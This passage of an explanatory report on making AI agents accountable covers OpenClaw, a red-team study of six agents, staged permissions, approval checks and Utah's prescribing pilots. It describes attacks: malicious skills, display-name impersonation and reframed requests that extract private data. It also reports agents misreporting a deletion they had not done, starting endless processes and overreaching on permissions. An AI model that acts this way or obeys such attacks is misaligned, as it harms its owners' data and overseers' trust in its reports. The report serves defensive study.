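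Amazon made the agent, employed the engineers and ran the service, so there was no other company to blame. Attributing the incident to "user error" still blames the individual engineer, although Amazon decides how its engineers get access to production systems. Amazon seems to have recognized this, because it now requires a second engineer to review such access. It explained the incident mainly to journalists, after a leak, and nobody outside the company had the power to demand the internal report.

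### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that drew wide attention in early 2026, after the Index's cut-off date. Its owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a model and talks to it through messaging apps. It can run commands, keep notes between conversations and act on a schedule. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that on a personal machine, OpenClaw can access all local files, logins and services by default. It can also rewrite its own operating instructions.

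If the office manager installed the assistant on a work laptop, it would start with access to nearly everything the manager can reach, and the manager would have to take access away. It is safer to start with no access and add what each job needs. The researchers ran their agents on separate virtual machines, behind a web page that asked for an access token. An owner who left such a page open to the internet would give strangers whatever access the agent had.

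Attackers can also reach an agent through add-ons called skills, which are text files of instructions that the agent reads before it works. A malicious skill is in effect a prompt injection that the owner installs. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration that very simple instructions in such files can make an agent leak data. By February 2026, The Decoder had published an article headlined *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*.

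Later versions fixed some faults, but a fix can also let an agent do more on its own. Scheduled tasks often failed to start during the study, and a version that the researchers installed on 10 February partly solved this. An OpenClaw agent that reliably starts scheduled tasks on its own is more useful, but it will also make more of its mistakes when its owner isn't watching.

Responsibility is also harder to assign than at Replit or Amazon. The person who installs OpenClaw is both its user and its deployer, and may not know what the default settings allow. The company that supplies the model didn't choose the permissions, and the people who wrote the free software never ran that copy.

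### Twenty researchers and six agents

Shapira and colleagues had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks talking to six OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. Four of the agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted use of a command line, in some cases with administrator rights.

The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. One agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the text of the emails. A filter for suspicious requests would have caught only the direct request.

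One attack worked because the agent judged identity by a display name. A researcher changed their display name to match the owner's. The agent refused their requests in the existing channel because it noticed that the account number was different. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative control. The researchers suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, which would help on that chat server but not on platforms without such numbers.

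The agents also reported success when they had failed. One researcher emailed an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so, after the researcher twice agreed, it wiped its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the mail company's website. The wipe had also broken the owner's email setup.

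Other failures were less dramatic but could be expensive. A researcher told two agents to reply to each other, and they kept talking for at least nine days. An agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs that would never stop, then reported that the setup was complete.

The records that exposed these failures were mostly outside the agents' control, on the chat server and at the mail company. An agent's notes about its own work are much weaker evidence, since an impostor got one agent to delete its notes. A company that relies on its agent's daily summary could lose both its data and the evidence of what happened.

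The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands, and another refused to alter a bank account number in stored emails, though it was technically able to. One agent warned another that a researcher was trying to extract information, and the two agreed to be more careful. Several of the worst failures involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but the researchers didn't try the same attacks on every agent, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of the models.

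The setup was more permissive than a careful company would choose, and parts of it were broken, so the study is weak evidence about well-designed products. It is good evidence that an agent can handle long technical tasks and still not keep track of whom it works for. Shapira and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whether the person who made the request or the people who built the agent without safeguards should be held responsible for a leak of private data.

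### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

Reported incidents don't show how often agents fail, because they don't give a full count of failures or of the occasions when one could have happened. Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate that rate. Several researchers tried the display-name trick without success before one found the version that worked, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. Similarly, the cases of agents leaving their test environments in 2026 show that such escapes happen, but not how often.

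Public databases have a similar problem on a larger scale. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each case, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Incidents per use would have fallen by about 69% if people used AI five times as much in 2025, but risen by about 24% if use grew by only a quarter. The database is also skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases, and it covers all kinds of AI harm, including faked videos and scam websites.

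The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on how people collect them. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automatically gathers cases from news in many languages and was averaging 326 a month by early 2026. The human editors had recorded about 30 a month in 2025. Neither figure is wrong, but treating either as the total number of failures could produce an error of a factor of ten.

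Asking organisations directly avoids some of the bias in news coverage. In a survey by Stanford and the consulting firm McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share of organisations that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. But organisations can report only the incidents they notice. One that keeps no usable logs of its agents may report few incidents because the agents work well or because it doesn't detect their failures.

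## Tying an agent's permissions to evidence and to a responsible person

Neither capability scores nor incident counts can show that an agent is safe, so deployers need another basis for deciding what to let it do. One principle that fits the evidence on testing and accountability is to widen an agent's permissions only as evidence accumulates about that agent in that use, and to give each permission a named owner who can explain why the agent has it and can revoke it.

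Each permission should rest on evidence about the specific agent and the specific use, and should have a named owner. The agent includes the model, the scaffold and the settings, because changing any of them can change what it does. The evidence should match the use because a good record of summarising mail is weak evidence about paying refunds. The owner needs real authority over the permission, because a junior clerk who can't switch the agent off can be blamed for harm but can't stop it.

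Hospitals similarly let trainee surgeons operate alone only after many supervised operations. But a surgeon's ability changes little from one year to the next, while a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight. An agent therefore also needs rules for losing permissions.

### What each control secures, and how it fails

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. It is the most dependable control because it works even when the model makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) applied its framework for agentic AI to OpenClaw. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything, and giving each agent its own account so that it doesn't use a person's login.

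Deployers grant too much access because narrow permissions take longer to set up. Agents can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it. Narrow permissions can also be unsafe in combination. An assistant that is allowed to read the customer list and send email can leak the list, even though each permission looks reasonable on its own.

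A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system that an agent may act. If it expires after a few minutes, a thief can't use it for long. IMDA suggests going further and never giving the agent real credentials. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a separate program replaces the placeholder with a token from a secure store for that one request. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it holds then gets only the placeholder. But the attacker can still trick the agent into making a harmful request, and the program will supply a valid token for it.

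An approval gate covers actions that the agent needs to be able to take but shouldn't take without a person's judgement. It has to be built into software outside the model, because the model can ignore a written instruction, as happened at Replit. IMDA advises testing gates with ordinary requests. If someone tells the agent to "clean up the folder", for example, it should show what it would delete and wait for approval. Testers should also check what the agent does when the person refuses.

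Logs let people reconstruct events. A useful log records the agent's steps, the approval and who gave it, and which model and permissions were in force that day. Simple mistakes can erase these records. IMDA points out that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart.

An agent that can edit its own log can also destroy the evidence. One defence is to store the log where the agent can add entries but not change them. Another is to chain the entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character:

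hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Each log entry's fingerprint depends on that entry and on the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the deployer should regularly send the latest one to an outsider. The chain also can't restore steps that the scaffold never recorded.

Verifiable identity lets other people tell whose agent they are dealing with. ChatGPT Agent's signatures identify only the product, but a fuller version would also state whom the agent acts for, what it may do and until when. A valid signature doesn't show that an action was proper, because a hijacked agent's requests carry one too. Dishonest operators will leave their agents unsigned, so signing helps most where websites don't let unsigned agents do anything consequential.

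A stop control has to work even if the agent has started other programs, as Shapira and colleagues' agents did. Pressing it should cancel scheduled tasks and revoke credentials. IMDA wants the off-switch, the network limits and the logging on a separate system that the agent can't modify. How much harm happens before the stop depends largely on speed:

actions before the stop ≤ rate limit × time until someone notices and acts

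If the office assistant may send at most 50 emails an hour and staff notice a fault after four hours, it will have sent at most 200 bad emails. Deployers can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing mail for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty. Irreversible actions, such as sending out a confidential document, need to be approved beforehand or forbidden.

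Incident reporting helps one office avoid another's mistakes. It fails when reporting leaves the person who reports worse off. A manager who likes an AI assistant may not report an incorrect email it sent if doing so means going back to approving every message. The company can find some of these unreported errors by checking a random sample of the assistant's emails itself.

### Why people approve what they haven't read

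Approval gates depend on people reading the requests, and many don't. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read more carefully when a request seems worth the effort.

In a controlled study, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

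Anthropic was testing its own product, shortly before making the automated check the default for most individual and team accounts. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. But even if people are three times as careful on their own projects, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

In this study, people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through. Together, people and the check would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. If the two had failed independently, people should have stopped about 16 of the 116. The two seem to miss some of the same commands, so a deployer who multiplies their separate miss rates will underestimate how often both fail.

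The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on a small set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. The check missed about one in six. It usually identified the danger but misread something the user had said as consent, such as taking a request to tidy up some code as permission to overwrite its history. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

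When an automated check replaces a clerk's approval click, the clerk no longer decides anything, so whoever chose the check and its settings has to explain what it let through.

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy in use, experienced users gave approval less often and interrupted more, which is consistent with this pattern. According to the study, some of the change may simply be users setting up the product as they prefer. Watching and interrupting can work when a programmer is at a screen, but it works badly for an agent that starts at night when an email arrives.

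A company should use few approval gates, place them only at consequential actions, and have each one show the information needed to decide. A manager who gets five requests a day, each showing the full address and the amount, can plausibly read them. The company can test this by planting mistakes in some requests and checking whether the manager catches them.

### An email agent in four stages

Suppose the office manager's company sends about 1,000 emails a month about invoices and wants its assistant to take them over. The table shows one way to do this in stages. At each stage, the agent has to pass the test before it gets the permission. The numbers are illustrative, and a company with more at stake would choose stricter ones.

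| Permission | Test | Threshold | Owner | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one mailbox | Summarises 200 old emails that staff have already dealt with | Misses at most 4 that needed an answer | Office manager | It misses a deadline, or can reach another mailbox |
| Drafts replies | Drafts 200 replies to old emails | At most 10 need a factual correction | Office manager | More than 5% of a week's drafts need one |
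| Sends with approval | Writes 300 drafts on current work, while approvers review 50 planted bad drafts | At most 3 of the 300 have a wrong recipient, amount or attachment, and approvers catch at least 45 of the 50 | Head of finance | Approvers miss more than one planted draft in ten in a month |
| Sends payment reminders alone | Writes 3,000 drafts under approval, and faces attacks from an outside tester | No serious error in the 3,000, and no successful attack | Managing director | One serious error, or a new model, tool or kind of email |

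During the read-only stage, the assistant has no tool for sending mail or opening web addresses, so a hostile email can't make it pass data to an attacker. If it fails at this stage, it loses access to the mailbox.

When the agent starts drafting messages, the main danger is that staff will trust a draft because it reads well. The company can measure this by comparing each draft with the version the manager sent. If the manager never changes anything, the drafts may be excellent, or the manager may not be reading them. The company can find out which by planting a few errors in the drafts and checking whether the manager corrects them.

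When an agent may send email only with approval, the mail server holds each message until a named person approves it. The approvers have to catch 90% of the planted drafts, which is demanding, since the testers in the Claude Code study caught 13.6%. If the staff can't reach 90%, the company should reduce the number of approvals until they can. The mail server discards the planted drafts, so one approved by mistake never reaches a customer.

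If the agent writes 3,000 drafts without a serious error, the highest plausible rate of serious errors is about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. At 1,000 emails a month, the company might still see one serious error a month. The company has to count errors in the agent's uncorrected drafts, because a count taken after correction would also reflect how well the approvers catch errors.

Whether one error a month is acceptable depends on the kind of error. An apology can fix a reminder for the wrong amount, but not a statement sent to the wrong customer. The agent's permission to send emails without approval should therefore exclude attachments, cover only addresses already in the customer records, and stop at, say, 100 emails a day. Anything else needs a person's approval.

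This stage saves the time a manager would spend approving emails. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 approvals a month take a little over eight hours. Some companies will decide that catching the errors is worth that time and keep requiring approval.

A smaller company that sends 100 emails a month would need two and a half years to collect 3,000 drafts, and its supplier would probably change the model several times before then. The company could keep approving every message, or narrow the agent's job until ordinary software guarantees the part that matters. For example, the agent could choose whom to remind while a fixed template takes the amount from the accounts. Results from other customers of the same product would help show how the model behaves, but not whether this company had set up its mailbox correctly.

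Permissions that could cause more harm have more senior owners. If an owner leaves the company, the permission should lapse until someone else accepts ownership of it.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried something similar with medicines. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. Physicians then check a weekly sample.

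The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it can't treat severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists other cases that the system must block or pass to a person, such as minors and pregnant patients. The page's general description of oversight differs somewhat from the schedule for Nolla. In the general description, two physicians approve every prescription at first, review becomes lighter only after physicians and the AI reach at least 95% agreement, and the final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases.

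Utah's scheme has the same parts as the email example. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the system to full physician review. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and the company must insure against harm the AI causes or be able to pay for it itself. The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for running and monitoring the system and forbids terms of service that exclude liability for medical harm.

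If an agent made no serious errors with 100 patients, its serious error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 600 patients, that upper limit would fall to 0.5%. This evidence may be enough for acne cream, where most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using it, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can kill.

In a sister pilot, Legion Health's system renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with it more than 98% of the time on the first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, before oversight drops to monthly samples. The first test allows at most four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with the system 4% of the time in the long run, it has about a 3% chance of passing, while a system with a 1% disagreement rate has about an 89% chance. So the first test separates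 mediocre systems from good ones fairly well, though it can't measure rare and serious errors.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of correctness. A physician who sees the AI's recommendation before forming an opinion may go along with it, for the same reasons that programmers click yes. Physicians also sometimes disagree with one another. In early data that the State of Utah presented on another pilot, by the company Doctronic, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

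Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its contract originally let the whole system advance after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. This ties the system's permissions much more closely to evidence, because a good record with blood pressure pills is poor evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants.

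Physicians had pressed for tighter supervision. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied the next day. The board called for a suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare, and a joint working group followed. After about three months of operation, Doctronic was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorised every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports no serious safety incidents at that point, but also no robust evidence of benefit.

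Naming a physician on every prescription makes it easy to find someone to question. But in the later stages, that physician will not have seen most of the prescriptions in advance, and could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures of a system the company designed. Utah reduces this risk by holding the company responsible too. The state may also lack the power to authorize the system on its own. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

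### What limits cost, and how people get round them

Limits make agents less useful, and users respond by removing them. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because prompts were making its engineers more inclined to turn off checks completely. If a company's official assistant is tiresome to use, staff may install OpenClaw on their laptops, where nobody sets limits or keeps logs.

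This is a good argument against frequent prompts but a weak one against least privilege, because users aren't interrupted by a read-only login or by a sandbox in which an agent can freely run programs. IMDA acknowledges that users face a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and asks them to accept the risks of broader access deliberately rather than by overlooking a default setting.

Logs also put privacy at risk, because a full record of an email assistant's work contains customers' letters and shows in detail how the manager spends the day. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that keeping agents consistent will probably require recording and comparing their interactions, which creates a risk of surveillance. A deployer can reduce these risks by logging message numbers, recipients and commands while leaving the text in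 the mail system, and by deleting entries after a fixed period. Utah requires companies to remove identifying details before outside auditors see individual records. But someone still has to decide what to keep and for how long, because a customer who complains after the deletion date will have no evidence.

People can also game thresholds. A prescribing system can raise its agreement rate by referring every difficult case to a physician. These referrals may be good for patients, and Utah tells companies to treat them as the system working correctly, but the agreement rate then covers only easy cases. Regulators therefore need to check both the agreement rate and the share of cases referred. In the office, a manager who wants to stop approving emails could classify a wrong amount as a minor slip or choose an easy month for the test.

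Repeating a test until the agent passes is harder to notice. An agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 emails has about a 5% chance of writing 3,000 without one. If the company quietly restarts the count after every failure, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The owner should define a serious error in writing beforehand, record every attempt and have someone with nothing to gain grade the results. Utah takes some of these precautions. Its regulators must approve each company's benchmarks, and the state publishes them and checks the key figures in the companies' reports.

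### How much autonomy to allow

Some researchers would limit an agent's autonomy no matter how good its track record. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. At the lowest of the five levels on their scale, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses which path the program takes, then which tools to call and with what settings, and then when to continue or stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and control passes from people to the system.

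"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that risks to people grow with each increase in an agent's autonomy, and that complete freedom to run code could let a system override human control. It concludes that systems that people still partly control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

How much the proposal would prohibit depends on what counts as a constraint. Programming agents constantly write and run new code, so on a strict reading it would rule out products that many people already use. If a sandbox or a limited login counts as a predefined constraint, those products are acceptable and the proposal is much closer to staged permissions. The remaining disagreement is about whether good evidence could ever justify removing the last limits. Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger case on rare, catastrophic harms, because no practical number of runs without incident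 could rule them out.

Anthropic would leave deployers more freedom. It wants policymakers to focus on people's ability to intervene rather than on rigid controls, according to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of the company's study. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in light rules, but the measurements of approval fatigue support its position on one point. If a law required people to approve every action, they would mostly approve without reviewing.

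Others would rely on liability and insurance. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for compulsory insurance and strict liability for harm from advanced AI, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. This approach is attractive because companies know their own business better than a regulator does and could choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. An insurer that had to pay for wrong refunds would soon ask how the company approves them.

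Liability works best for frequent, modest losses. A firm with $200,000 in assets has little more to lose from a $10 million accident than from a $200,000 one, which is the argument for compulsory insurance. Insurers also need failure rates to set a price, and few deployers have measured them. A victim can claim only after finding out whose agent did the damage. Liability therefore depends on the same logs and identities as the other approaches. It can strengthen staged permissions by giving the owner a financial reason to take them seriously, and Utah uses it this way.

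For most office work, staged permissions with a few fixed limits seem the best of these options, because they let people give a useful agent more freedom based on its record, without relying on the model's general reputation. Some of the thresholds could be minimum reliability scores like those Rabanser and colleagues propose.

### Rules for agents in late 2026

Singapore's framework comes closest to putting the principle into official guidance. IMDA calls for "graduated autonomy", in which agents fully automate low-risk work but need a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The framework is advisory, and its case study describes its contents as practices that users "can consider adopting". IMDA also concedes that some tools don't exist yet. As of May 2026, engineers were still developing standard protocols for giving agents fine-grained permissions based on their role.

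The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on this problem in early 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents against attack, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, authorise them and trace their actions. NIST's guidance is voluntary, though government buyers and large companies often write it into contracts.

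The European Union's AI Act is binding law but has no separate category for agents. It covers them through its definition of an AI system, which includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A provider must build a high-risk system so that it logs events automatically and a person can oversee and stop it. A deployer must keep the logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. These people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output.

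Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until as late as December 2027. The furniture shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway. The main duty that applies to it is to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

| Rules | Conditions of accountability they cover | Whether they bind |
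|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Identity, authority, records, a responsible person and stopping, but little on compensation | No |
| NIST's work on agents | Identity, authority and records | No, unless a contract requires it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Records, stopping, competent overseers, and a right to an explanation of some decisions | Yes, once the duties apply |
| EU AI Act, other agents that deal with people | Part of identity: people must know that it is an AI | Yes |
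| Utah's pilot agreements | Authority, records, a named physician, stopping, and protection of patients' remedies | Yes, for the companies that signed |

Of these, only Utah's agreements make a company produce evidence about a particular agent before that agent gets more freedom. Utah could require this because prescribing already requires a licence, so the state had a permission to grant or withhold. A company doesn't need a licence to let an assistant answer its email. For agents like that, the deployer has to set the stages itself, unless a customer or an insurer demands them.
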